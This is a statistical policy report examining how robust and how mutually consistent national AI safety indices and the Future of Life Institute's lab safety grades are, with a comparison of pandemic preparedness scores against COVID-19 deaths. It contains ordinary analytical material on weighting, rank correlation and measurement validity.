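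| Country | Tortoise 2023 | Random weights | Random weights, same order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The top three did not move, but every other country in the top ten changed rank in at least one column. The United Kingdom kept 4th place only when research and commercial ventures counted most. South Korea rose two places with completely random weights and fell three when the weights followed Tortoise's order, which suggests that it does relatively well on pillars to which Tortoise gives little weight. Across all 62 countries, the ranking from completely random weights reversed the order of about 30% of pairs.

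Agreeing on which pillars matter most therefore settles some of the dispute without exact weights. This is a realistic aim for an AI safety index, because experts who might never agree to give incident response a weight of 22% might still agree that it should count for more than research papers.

Campello and colleagues conclude that their own rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because they lie closer to the simulated ones. That closeness is almost guaranteed, since they built each ranking from the majority result of those simulations. Completely random weights are not neutral either, because on average they give each of the seven pillars a seventh of the total, so government strategy counts for more than three times as much as Tortoise intended.

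### Discounting correlated pillars

In the same paper, Campello and colleagues corrected for correlation between pillars. Research had the largest weight even though it had a correlation of 0.86 with commercial ventures, 0.85 with development and 0.76 with talent. They used a formula called the Choquet integral, which moves some of the weight from two correlated pillars to whichever has the higher score.

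Suppose two pillars have equal weights and the formula moves 40% of the total weight in this way. A country with scores of 90 and 50 then gets

0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 78

A country that scores 90 on one pillar and 50 on the other has an ordinary average of 70. The Choquet integral gives it a higher score, because the formula treats the second pillar as largely a repetition of the first, so the 50 lowers the result less. A country with 70 on both pillars gets 70 under either method.

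With Tortoise's own weights, this correction changed little at the top. In the version the paper describes as fairer, Canada swapped places with South Korea, and Israel with Germany, while the rest of the top ten did not move. A second version, with stronger corrections, moved South Korea up to 4th, ahead of the United Kingdom, and India replaced Finland in 10th place.

The method has a serious drawback for measuring safety. Two safeguards can be correlated across countries simply because rich countries tend to have both, even if each is useless without the other. This might well be true of incident reporting laws and the staff to read the reports. The Choquet integral would then give a country credit for the better of the two, although whether anybody acts depends on the worse one.

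### Reweighting the lab grades

The Future of Life Institute averages its six domains equally and publishes no rank intervals, but its letter grades are enough for a rough recalculation. The figures that follow, which are not the institute's own, come from converting each July 2026 letter to points on its scale (a C+ is 2.3, a D− is 0.7 and an F is 0) and then varying the weights.

Most of the order stays the same whatever weights are chosen. On letter grades, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind dominates Meta. One company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs, far more than one would expect if the six domains measured unrelated things.

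Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment after rounding, but the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads in this domain, so, strictly speaking, Anthropic does not dominate OpenAI. This exception hardly matters, because two scores that both round down to a C+ can differ by at most 0.4. If the other five domains counted equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have the same letter in three domains, so rounding could hide a reversal there too. Google DeepMind has a higher letter than Meta in all six domains, so rounding could not reverse their order.

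The other five pairs all involve Meta or xAI, and their order depends heavily on the current harms domain, which covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use. This domain counts for 16.7% under equal weighting. The table gives the weight at which each pair's order would change if the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally.

| Change in the order | Weight of current harms, from the letters | Weight that also fits the published totals |
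|---|---|---|
| xAI passes Z.ai | below 10.5% | below 6% at most |
| xAI passes Alibaba | below 3.4% | below 7% at most |
| DeepSeek passes xAI | above 36% | above 29% at least |
| Alibaba passes Meta | above 39% | above a figure between 38% and 50% |
| Z.ai passes Meta | above 44% | above a figure between 37% and 49% |

As an example, xAI's letters outside current harms add up to 2.7 points and Z.ai's to 1.7. Z.ai has 1.7 for current harms and xAI has 0. If current harms has weight w, each of the other domains has a weight of (1 − w)/5, and xAI is ahead when

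(1 − w)/5 × (2.7 − 1.7) > 1.7w

This holds when w is below 0.2/1.9, or 10.5%.

The last column is needed because letter grades are less precise than the domain scores behind them. Z.ai's published score of 0.88 is 0.23 above xAI's, but the gap calculated from the letters alone is only 0.12. The domain scores must therefore favour Z.ai more than the letters suggest. Even with the values most favourable to xAI that fit both the letters and the totals, xAI would pass Z.ai only if current harms had a weight below about 6%. With less favourable values, xAI might not pass Z.ai even if the institute dropped that domain completely.

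Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might give current harms almost no weight, and someone who thinks the institute pays too little attention to people already being hurt might give them 40%. The second reader could reasonably rank both Z.ai and Alibaba above Meta. But neither weighting would move any of the six lower companies into the top three.

Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba is too small to be meaningful, and Alibaba has slightly better letter grades. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one changed an F to a D, the company's total would rise by 1/42, or about 0.024 points, which is more than twice Z.ai's lead.

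Disagreement between reviewers probably adds more uncertainty than the weights do. Recalculating the rankings with one reviewer left out at a time would show which companies change places, and GIRAI's pre-audit did the same with indicators. Only the institute has the individual grades, but it could publish the resulting range of ranks for each company without revealing who gave which grade.

### Comparing one edition with the next

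A country or company can change rank between two editions because it changed, because the method changed, or because its rivals changed. Adeleke and colleagues handle this well. They reorganised GIRAI from three dimensions into five and changed how it treats general conditions in a country, so they advise against comparing overall scores from 2024 and 2026. Instead, they match 14 of the 2026 indicators with the closest equivalents in the first edition. They compare only simple facts, such as whether a policy framework existed, whether it was binding and whether the government had at least one initiative on the subject. Where an indicator's definition had changed substantially, they reclassified the old evidence under the new definition.

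The Future of Life Institute does compare overall results, on the grounds that its indicators have stayed largely stable. Its July 2026 scorecard shows each company's previous grade, with arrows for rises and falls. OpenAI has a downward arrow because its grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just enough to cross the C+ threshold.

xAI's fall from 4th to 7th is much larger, and the institute lists it among its main findings. The company's score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. In the meantime, the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Both seem likely to count against xAI, so they may have caused the fall.

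The two new indicators probably did not put xAI below Alibaba. Both belong to the current harms domain, where the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already given xAI an F. Within the range of an F, xAI can have lost at most 0.7 points in that domain, or 0.12 points overall. Adding those 0.12 points back would give it 0.77, still below Alibaba's 0.87.

The new indicators could also have helped xAI's rivals. Z.ai's grade for current harms rose from a D to a C−, and Alibaba's from a D+ to a C−. If both had kept their December scores in that domain, Z.ai would score between 0.71 and 0.81 and Alibaba between 0.75 and 0.87, still above xAI's 0.65. Only an unlikely combination of hidden scores would put xAI back ahead of either. Meta passed xAI even though Meta's grade for current harms fell.

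xAI fell from a C to a D for information sharing, from a D to an F for governance, and by one step each for risk assessment and safety frameworks. It had answered the institute's survey in December but not in July. The survey asks 16 questions about whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators, so not answering could easily have lowered both of the grades that fell most. Meta answered in July but not in December, and its grades for information sharing and governance both rose.

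DeepSeek's results make this explanation less convincing. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek answered neither the December survey nor the July one, yet its score fell from 1.02 to 0.47, a slightly larger drop than xAI's. Z.ai answered both, and its grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing all fell. Something other than the survey was therefore lowering the grades of several weaker companies at once. The companies may have done less while their models became more dangerous, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Two of December's eight reviewers had also left the panel, and one new reviewer had joined.

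A small change in score can also cause a fall of three places. In December, the companies ranked 4th to 8th were within 0.19 points of each other, so xAI could have dropped to the bottom of the table by losing 0.2 points. It lost more than twice that, which suggests that either the company or the grading changed. To find out which, the institute could ask the July panel to regrade December's evidence without telling it which edition the evidence came from.

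### What a stable ranking can hide

Recalculation tests the choices that an index's builders make after collecting the data, so it can't reveal mistakes in the data. GIAIS credited Argentina's police unit as an AI safety institution. No change of weights would correct that mistake, and an audit might even report that Argentina's rank was stable.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that an index measures what it is named for. Weights matter little when indicators are strongly correlated, so an index of "AI safety preparedness" made up of six measures of national wealth would pass almost any test of this kind while measuring only wealth. Adding an indicator of something separate, such as whether a government has rehearsed an AI emergency, would probably make the ranking less stable but more useful.

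The same caution applies to the lab grades. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one dominates the other, perhaps because a lab that takes safety seriously does so in every domain. But a lab that publishes a lot also gives reviewers something to credit in every domain, which would produce the same pattern even if its safeguards were no better than those of a more secretive rival. Changing the weights can't separate these explanations, because openness would raise all six scores together.

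## Whether different indices agree

When two indices rank countries in much the same order, each gains some support, because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If the teams used the same data, though, both indices may share its errors. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because one of the indices may be wrong or they may measure different things.

### Country rankings side by side

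The table compares the *Global Index for AI Safety* (GIAIS), the 2026 edition of GIRAI and the 2025 Oxford Insights index. The number in brackets is each country's place among the 35 that appear in all three.

| Country | GIAIS (40 countries) | GIRAI (135) | Oxford Insights (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 (1) | 27 (19) | 1 (1) |
| United Kingdom | 2 (2) | 7 (7) | 3 (3) |
| China | 3 (3) | 42 (26) | 8 (8) |
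| South Korea | 4 (4) | 37 (22) | 5 (5) |
| Singapore | 6 (6) | 40 (24) | 7 (7) |
| Germany | 9 (9) | 6 (6) | 6 (6) |
| Argentina | 13 (13) | 65 (32) | 56 (31) |
| Norway | 28 (26) | 1 (1) | 10 (10) |
| Ireland | 29 (27) | 3 (3) | 17 (16) |
| Belgium | 39 (34) | 16 (11) | 30 (24) |

A rank correlation summarises how well two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries, Spearman's version is

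ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The correlations here are this report's own calculations, which apply this formula to the published ranks and scores. For GIAIS and GIRAI, the squared differences add up to 7,026, so ρ = 1 − 42,156/42,840 = 0.02. A country's rank in one is almost no help in guessing its rank in the other. The correlation is 0.74 between GIAIS and Oxford Insights, and 0.46 between Oxford Insights and GIRAI.

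These figures depend on which countries the indices share. GIRAI leaves out Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Russia and Türkiye. Oxford Insights ranks the three Nordic countries much higher than GIAIS does, and Russia and Türkiye much lower. Across all 40 GIAIS countries, the correlation between GIAIS and Oxford Insights falls from 0.74 to 0.60.

The IMF advises against ranking countries by its index of adoption readiness, but journalists do it anyway. CoinGeek's *IMF Singapore Denmark US most prepared for AI* lists Singapore, Denmark, the United States, the Netherlands and Estonia as the top five of 174. NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness* puts China 31st and India 72nd. Denmark, second in the IMF index, is 37th of 40 in GIAIS. These rankings are compatible, since a country can be well placed to use AI and have no AI safety institute, but they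 would seem to conflict to someone who took both indices for measures of "AI preparedness".

### What GIAIS and Oxford Insights agree about

The agreement between GIAIS and Oxford Insights comes from the highest-ranked countries. The top 12 countries in GIAIS are all among the top 15 in Oxford Insights. For the other 28, whose GIAIS scores are mostly very close together, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.01.

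Iida and colleagues also publish each country's scores on their six pillars, which allows a more informative test. An index of safety preparedness should agree more closely with their Resilience pillar, which includes preparing for new risks, than with their pillar for the maturity of the AI industry. The table gives rank correlations for the 35 shared countries.

| Oxford Insights pillar | Correlation with GIAIS | Correlation with GIRAI |
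|---|---|---|
| Development and diffusion (mainly the AI industry) | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| AI infrastructure | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Resilience | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Governance | 0.30 | 0.49 |

GIAIS agrees most with the pillars for industry and computing infrastructure, and least with the one for governance. GIRAI shows roughly the opposite pattern, as expected for an index of rights-based governance. Denmark has the highest Resilience score of all 195 countries but ranks fourth from last in GIAIS.

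The level of development of a country's AI industry predicts much of its GIAIS rank, so it is doubtful that the index adds much about safety in particular. The link could plausibly reflect real differences in preparedness, since countries with a large AI industry have more safety researchers and more reason to set up an institute. Resilience is also an imperfect yardstick because it covers more than safety.

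### Why ratings disagree

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. One reason for the difference is that creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined, as the probability of default, while ESG performance, like AI safety preparedness, has no agreed definition.

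The study divides the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: two agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. One might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases over labour.
- Weight: they disagree about how much each thing matters.

To separate the effects of measurement, scope and weight, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall rating from its category scores. This simple model fitted the ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy, so they could compare the agencies category by category. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

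The split depends on how broad the categories are. If only identical indicators had counted as a match, all of the disagreement would have been due to scope, because no two agencies would have shared an indicator. But another organisation's categories gave consistent results, as did data from a different year. The low figure for weight matters most here, because people so often argue about the weights in composite indices.

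Scope probably explains more of the disagreement between GIAIS and GIRAI than of the disagreement between ESG ratings. Only two of GIRAI's indicators closely match something in GIAIS: policy on AI safety and security, and general cybersecurity. Together they make up 4.2% of the GIRAI score. Three of the 12 dimensions in GIAIS, on cybersecurity, laws, and policy frameworks, closely match something in GIRAI. They make up a quarter of the GIAIS score if GIAIS weights its pillars, and the dimensions within them, equally.

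Differences in measurement also contribute to the disagreement where the two indices overlap. GIAIS left the EU's AI Act off its list of safety laws, whereas Adeleke and colleagues accept it in some cases as equivalent to a national law. All ten EU members among the 35 countries rank higher in GIRAI than in GIAIS, with an average rank of 8.5 versus 22.1. The AI Act can't fully explain this gap, because GIRAI scores also depend on things like the rule of law. Without the ten EU members, the correlation between the two indices rises only to 0.16.

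Different weights would not reconcile the two rankings. In the rank intervals that Adeleke and colleagues publish, which include equal and random weights, the United States places no higher than 21st, South Korea 37th, Singapore 38th and China 40th. Putting these four countries at the top would probably require giving almost no weight to most of what GIRAI measures, which would make it a different index.

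In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) say that ESG scores contain some signal despite the disagreement. They also oppose making all agencies use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. The same argument applies to AI indices. Two indices that disagree may be more useful than a single official one whose mistakes are harder to notice.

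### Dates and corrections

Berg and colleagues compared ratings from the same year, but the AI indices cover different periods, which is another source of disagreement. The IMF index describes 2023, GIAIS came out in February 2025, and GIRAI's researchers collected evidence from November 2023 to September 2025.

An index can also disagree with its own earlier edition. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) ranked the United States fifth when it announced GIRAI's first edition, behind the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. At that time, GIRAI and GIAIS would have seemed to agree about the United States. GIRAI now ranks it 27th, but the method has changed too much for the two ranks to be comparable. For example, the first edition credited the work of universities, companies and civil society groups, while the second counts only civil society. That change may well have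 lowered the United States' rank, because the country has many AI companies and research universities.

Simple mistakes cause smaller differences. Oxford Insights published its 2025 index in December and replaced it in January 2026 because some scores and ranks were wrong. By then newspapers had reported the first version. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the Philippines in 49th place, South Korea in 8th and China in 6th. In the corrected version they are 43rd, 5th and 8th. Ukraine, whose government had celebrated 40th place, moved to 41st.

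### Whether the indices follow national wealth

Rich countries tend to have more researchers, better internet access and more effective governments. Two indices could therefore agree simply because both track wealth.

The evidence is clearest for the IMF index. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) compared it with economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. Countries with higher complexity usually have higher incomes. Across 125 countries, the correlation between the index and complexity was 0.89, and the countries with the highest AI preparedness scores were all high-income. Some of this correlation is built in, because the IMF index counts research spending, scientific papers and openness to trade.

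Mandon also tested which of 67 historical, political and economic characteristics best predicted the IMF scores. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the strongest predictors. Since the 2023 scores are so closely related to conditions in 1960, they can't depend very much on what governments have done about AI. This is reasonable for a measure of general readiness to adopt a technology, but it would be a serious fault in a measure of safety preparedness.

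Comparing only countries of similar wealth tests whether wealth explains the agreement between the other indices. The World Bank classed 24 of the 35 shared countries as high-income based on 2023 data. Among these, the correlation between Oxford Insights and GIRAI falls from 0.46 to 0.15. Some fall is normal when countries are more alike, but one this large suggests that the two indices agree mainly in scoring rich countries higher. The correlation between Oxford Insights and GIAIS is 0.78 among the high-income countries, slightly higher than before, so wealth doesn't explain why those two agree. The strength of a country's AI industry is a more likely explanation.

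Of the four indices, GIRAI is the least tied to income. It ranks Kyrgyzstan 31st and Nigeria 38th, ahead of Singapore and Israel, while Qatar is 52nd and Saudi Arabia 67th. The Oxford Insights index ranks Kyrgyzstan 119th.

To allow for countries' different starting points, Mandon predicts each country's score from its economic complexity and looks for countries that do better than predicted. Rwanda is the only low-income country that both beats its prediction and passes his minimum score. Compilers of a safety index could do the same with income, to show which governments had done more than their wealth would suggest. But the gap between actual and predicted scores also includes any errors in the data, so a small gap would mean little. A country also needs enough capacity to handle an accident, however well it scores for its income.

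### Whether lab scorecards agree

SaferAI's ranking of safety frameworks and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index each cover part of what the Future of Life Institute grades. In the institute's July 2026 grades, labs rank in almost the same order on safety frameworks as they do overall. The only clear exception is xAI, which ranks ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba on frameworks but behind them overall.

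The institute's reviewers worked from SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so SaferAI's ratings don't independently support the institute's. If the two organisations rank the labs alike, it mainly shows that two groups of readers judged the same documents similarly. Agreement with a transparency index would also be ambiguous, because the institute's own grades depend on disclosure.

Test results are more independent. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard ranks its eight labs in the same order as the institute does, except that it swaps Google DeepMind, which the institute ranks third of the eight, and xAI, which the institute ranks sixth. The rank correlation is 0.79. These results are one of the 37 indicators that the institute's reviewers saw, so the two rankings are not fully independent, but a single indicator is unlikely to have produced so close a match.

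This is the best evidence that the institute's grades are related to how models behave, but it covers only eight labs, and other tests match the grades less closely. Z.ai comes first on AIR-Bench and Alibaba on HELM Safety, although the institute gives both a D− overall. The tests also don't measure whether a lab would protect its models from theft or respond well to an accident.

Agreement between domains needs similar caution. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect" in ESG ratings, where a company that did well in one category tended to do well in the same agency's other categories. After allowing for the company and category being rated, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The institute's reviewers may be prone to the same effect if they form a general opinion of a lab and carry it from one domain to the next. That could partly explain why the stronger labs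 lead in nearly every domain. Having entirely separate reviewers grade each domain would help test this.

Countries that rank high can also have labs that rank low. France is 2nd in Oxford Insights, 4th in GIRAI and 8th in GIAIS, but its leading lab, Mistral, is last in the institute's ranking. China is 3rd in GIAIS, while its three graded labs are 5th, 6th and 8th of nine. A country can have good laws and a careless AI industry, at least until the government enforces those laws. A high national rank is therefore weak evidence that a country's AI companies are safe, even though its ability to prevent harm depends on them as well as on its government.

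### Shared data and shared experts

GIAIS and GIRAI share cybersecurity scores, and GIRAI and the IMF index both use World Bank governance indicators, though different ones. In GIRAI, the World Bank's rule-of-law measure counts for only 3% of the score, and cybersecurity for less. These shares are too small to produce much agreement, and GIAIS and GIRAI hardly agree anyway.

Lab scorecards share more of their evidence. Besides SaferAI's material, the Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of the labs' safety research. If that list omitted important work before the last update, both scorecards could give a lab too little credit. GIAIS in turn uses some of the institute's 2024 grades, so if American labs do well in the institute's ranking and the United States does well in GIAIS, the two results partly reflect the same judgments, though the effect on the GIAIS total is small.

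Yi Zeng worked on both GIAIS and the institute's lab grades. Another of the institute's reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the CAIS Statement on AI Risk, for which GIAIS gives countries credit. These connections aren't evidence of bias. AI safety is a small field, and an index that excluded everyone connected to another index would lose many of the best-qualified people. But because individual reviewers' grades are confidential, outsiders can't check how much any one reviewer affected the result.

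## Pandemic preparedness scores against COVID-19 deaths

Two indices may agree with each other and yet both fail to predict how countries cope with a real emergency. COVID-19 made it possible to check this for two pandemic preparedness scores, including the October 2019 Global Health Security (GHS) Index.

The first comparisons of preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths suggested that countries with higher scores had done worse. Later studies used better estimates of deaths and mostly found the opposite. But whether researchers find a benefit, and how large it is, depends on whose estimates they use.

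### Two scores older than the pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the GHS Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It covers 195 countries. The 2019 edition consists of 140 questions that researchers answered from public sources, grouped into 34 indicators and six categories:

- prevention, such as immunisation and safety in laboratories
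- detection and reporting
- rapid response
- the health system
- compliance with international norms
- risk environment, which includes how effective the government is, how resilient society is and how good the infrastructure is

The index's makers gave the indicators within a category fairly similar weights. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries, lists them. In the prevention category, the weights run from 14.4% for oversight of dangerous research to 19.5% for immunisation. In the response category, planning for an emergency counts for 15.7% and rehearsing the plans for 13.7%.

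The United States came first in the GHS Index with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second with 77.9. Equatorial Guinea was last with 16.2, and the average was 40.2. Like the national AI indices, the GHS Index can miss capacities that a government has not documented and give points for plans that nobody would follow.

The second score comes from the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. Countries volunteer for it, and outside experts work with each government to assess 19 technical areas. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) explains that the evaluation is meant to help a country track its own progress, not to compare countries. Researchers still compare countries using the ReadyScore, the average score across the 19 areas on a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-six countries had taken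 part by the time of that study. Canada had the highest ReadyScore, 93, and the average was 54.

COVID-19 was a rare test of these scores because their makers had fixed them beforehand and could not adjust the weights to suit the result. It also reached almost every country within months, whereas most disasters affect too few countries for a statistical comparison. Some later studies use the 2021 edition of the GHS Index, which appeared after the pandemic began, but those that repeated their main calculations with the 2019 edition got much the same results.

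The GHS Index had earlier passed an easier test. *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* (Boyd, Wilson and Nelson, 2020) found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the index and the ReadyScore. This is good convergent validity, although the two measures are not fully independent, because countries earn index points for completing the evaluation behind the ReadyScore. Countries with higher index scores also tended to have fewer deaths from communicable diseases (a correlation of −0.56). After controls for several national characteristics, the share of deaths due to these diseases was 4.8% lower for every ten points on the index.

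That second result is less impressive than it looks. In rich countries with old populations, infections cause a small share of deaths partly because so many people live long enough to die of cancer or heart disease. Statistical controls can remove only some of that effect. Coping with familiar diseases every year is also a different task from responding to a new one.

### Early results with the wrong sign

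Haider and colleagues compared countries' GHS Index scores and ReadyScores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlations were 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the ReadyScore, so countries that looked better prepared tended to report more deaths. Neither score was a significant predictor once the model included other national characteristics. The share of people aged 65 and over was a significant predictor, and each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

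They also tested whether prepared countries had detected their first case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. Air travel from affected Chinese cities explained most of the differences in timing, and the preparedness scores added very little. But the regression could include only countries that had detected a case, and just two of the 26 were in the index's "least prepared" group. It left out any country that had the virus in February but failed to detect it, which is the kind of failure the index should forecast.

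Other early studies reached similar conclusions. Aitken, Chin, Liew and colleagues (2020) reported that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "but in the opposite direction". Abbey, Khalifa, Oduwole and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, had responded.

Similar results continued to appear after the first year. *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity* (2023) reports 157,133 more cases and 1,406 more deaths for each extra point on the index. These must be national totals, not rates, because the 60-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries would otherwise mean more than nine million extra cases per million people. Totals depend heavily on population, so they are a poor measure of how well a country coped. The same analysis found that each extra point went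 with 0.57 more fully vaccinated people per 100, which is a more plausible sign of capacity.

### How better-prepared countries could look worse

Reported deaths depend on a country's ability to test patients and record causes of death, which is part of what a preparedness index measures. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated how complete death records were by dividing reported deaths by modelled totals. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A country with weak surveillance could therefore report few deaths even if many people died.

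Researchers can avoid relying on diagnoses by using excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. But excess deaths don't correct for age. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations.

To adjust for age, researchers can calculate how many people would have died if each age group in a country had faced the death rate of a reference country. They then divide the actual excess deaths by that number:

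comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ)

Here pᵢ is the number of people in age group i and uᵢ is that group's death rate in the reference country. A ratio below 1 means fewer people died than expected given the country's age structure.

Suppose countries H and L each have ten million people. H has a high preparedness score, 20% of its people are 65 or older, and it records 75% of its excess deaths. L has a low score, 3% of its people are 65 or older, and it records 10% of its excess deaths. In the reference country, 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 died, as did 1,000 of every 100,000 people aged 65 or older. The figures in the table are per 100,000 people, except for the ratio.

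| Measure | Country H | Country L |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 150 | 12 |
| Excess deaths | 200 | 120 |
| Deaths expected from age structure | 240 | 78.5 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.83 | 1.53 |

H seems to have done more than 12 times worse than L on reported deaths, and it still looks worse on excess deaths. The adjustment for age makes it clear that H protected its people better.

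Early death counts were also misleading because the virus reached well-connected countries first. In the middle of 2020, these countries had more deaths than countries it had hardly touched. *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (2022) followed 20 European countries through the pandemic. In July 2020, the correlation between the index and reported deaths per person was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of the year, was −0.55 in July 2021, and reached −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates at the start of this period, and a year later they were among the five with the highest.

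Islands also complicate the comparison. A small island state may have few laboratories and a low score, but it can close its borders and keep the virus out. Its low death rate then counts as evidence against the index, although the index was not designed to measure geographic isolation.

### Results with corrected deaths

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) examined 85 countries and concluded that highly developed countries appeared to fare worse largely because of simple methods and misclassified deaths. It measured severity as the ratio of deaths to recoveries in the first wave, which does not depend on how fast the virus spread. When the index's categories were analysed one at a time, higher scores in each were associated with greater severity. Once the models included age, the date the epidemic arrived and other factors, age was the main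 predictor of severity and the index mattered little.

This explains most of the embarrassing result, but it does not show that preparedness saved lives. The detection category still had a small association with greater severity in the fuller models. The study's best evidence for the index is that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths not attributed to COVID-19, which is mainly evidence of better record-keeping.

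Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did find that higher index scores were associated with fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age. They took the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries for 2020 and 2021, and adjusted for age by calculating comparative mortality ratios with the United States as the reference. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. Controlling for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37), a worthwhile difference given the world average ratio of 1.79.

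Several of the researchers worked for organisations that produce the index, but they published a check that undermines their main result. When they replaced IHME's estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. The change in the ratio for a score five points higher became +0.07 and +0.01 respectively, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

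The three sets of estimates differ most where records are worst. For countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sets rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite post-mortem research in Zambia that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates, but IHME had to model deaths in almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia from other characteristics of the countries. If those characteristics overlap with what the index measures, part of the association between scores and deaths would come from the model.

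The age adjustment may also favour the index. Death rates by age were available for only 22 countries, all in Europe, North America and north-east Asia. Using one country's rates rather than another's made almost no difference, but COVID-19 deaths in poorer countries may have been less concentrated among old people. In that case, the method underestimates expected deaths in countries with young populations and makes their ratios too high.

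In the 2024 study, Ledesma and colleagues applied the corrections one at a time, which shows how much each contributes. The table gives the estimated change in the death rate for a 10% higher score, for example 44 points compared with 40. All the estimates are adjusted for income and cover the first 100 and first 300 days after a country's first reported case, before most people could get a vaccine.

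| Deaths used | GHS Index, 100 days | GHS Index, 300 days | ReadyScore, 100 days | ReadyScore, 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | +3% | +9% | +1% | +6% |
| Corrected for under-reporting | −7% | −1% | −13% | −8% |
| Also adjusted for age | −16% | −10% | −19% | −15% |

Correcting for under-reporting removes the apparent link between higher preparedness scores and more deaths, but neither score shows a clear benefit without the age adjustment as well. Even then, the confidence interval for the GHS Index at 300 days reaches zero. The ReadyScore does slightly better than the GHS Index, but it covers fewer countries, all of which volunteered to be assessed.

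The larger effect at 100 days could mean that preparation helps most at the start of a pandemic, when governments have to use what they already have. It could also come from counting days from each country's first reported case. A country with poor testing reports that case late, when the virus has already spread, so its first 100 days include a more advanced epidemic. That would make unprepared countries look worse at first, and the difference would shrink later, as it does in the table.

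These corrections also depend on IHME's figures. The 2024 study compared reported deaths with each of the three sets of excess-death estimates. Countries with higher scores had clearly more complete records only in IHME's estimates.

### Islands and everyone else

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index: Useful for guiding pandemic preparedness*, summarise a December 2025 study that analysed 47 island jurisdictions separately from 142 others. Any jurisdiction surrounded by water counted as an island, including the United Kingdom and Singapore. The study compared 2019 index scores with age-adjusted excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, controlling for income and government corruption.

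Non-island countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher corresponded to 26.7 fewer. Scores had no meaningful relationship with deaths among islands, which averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere.

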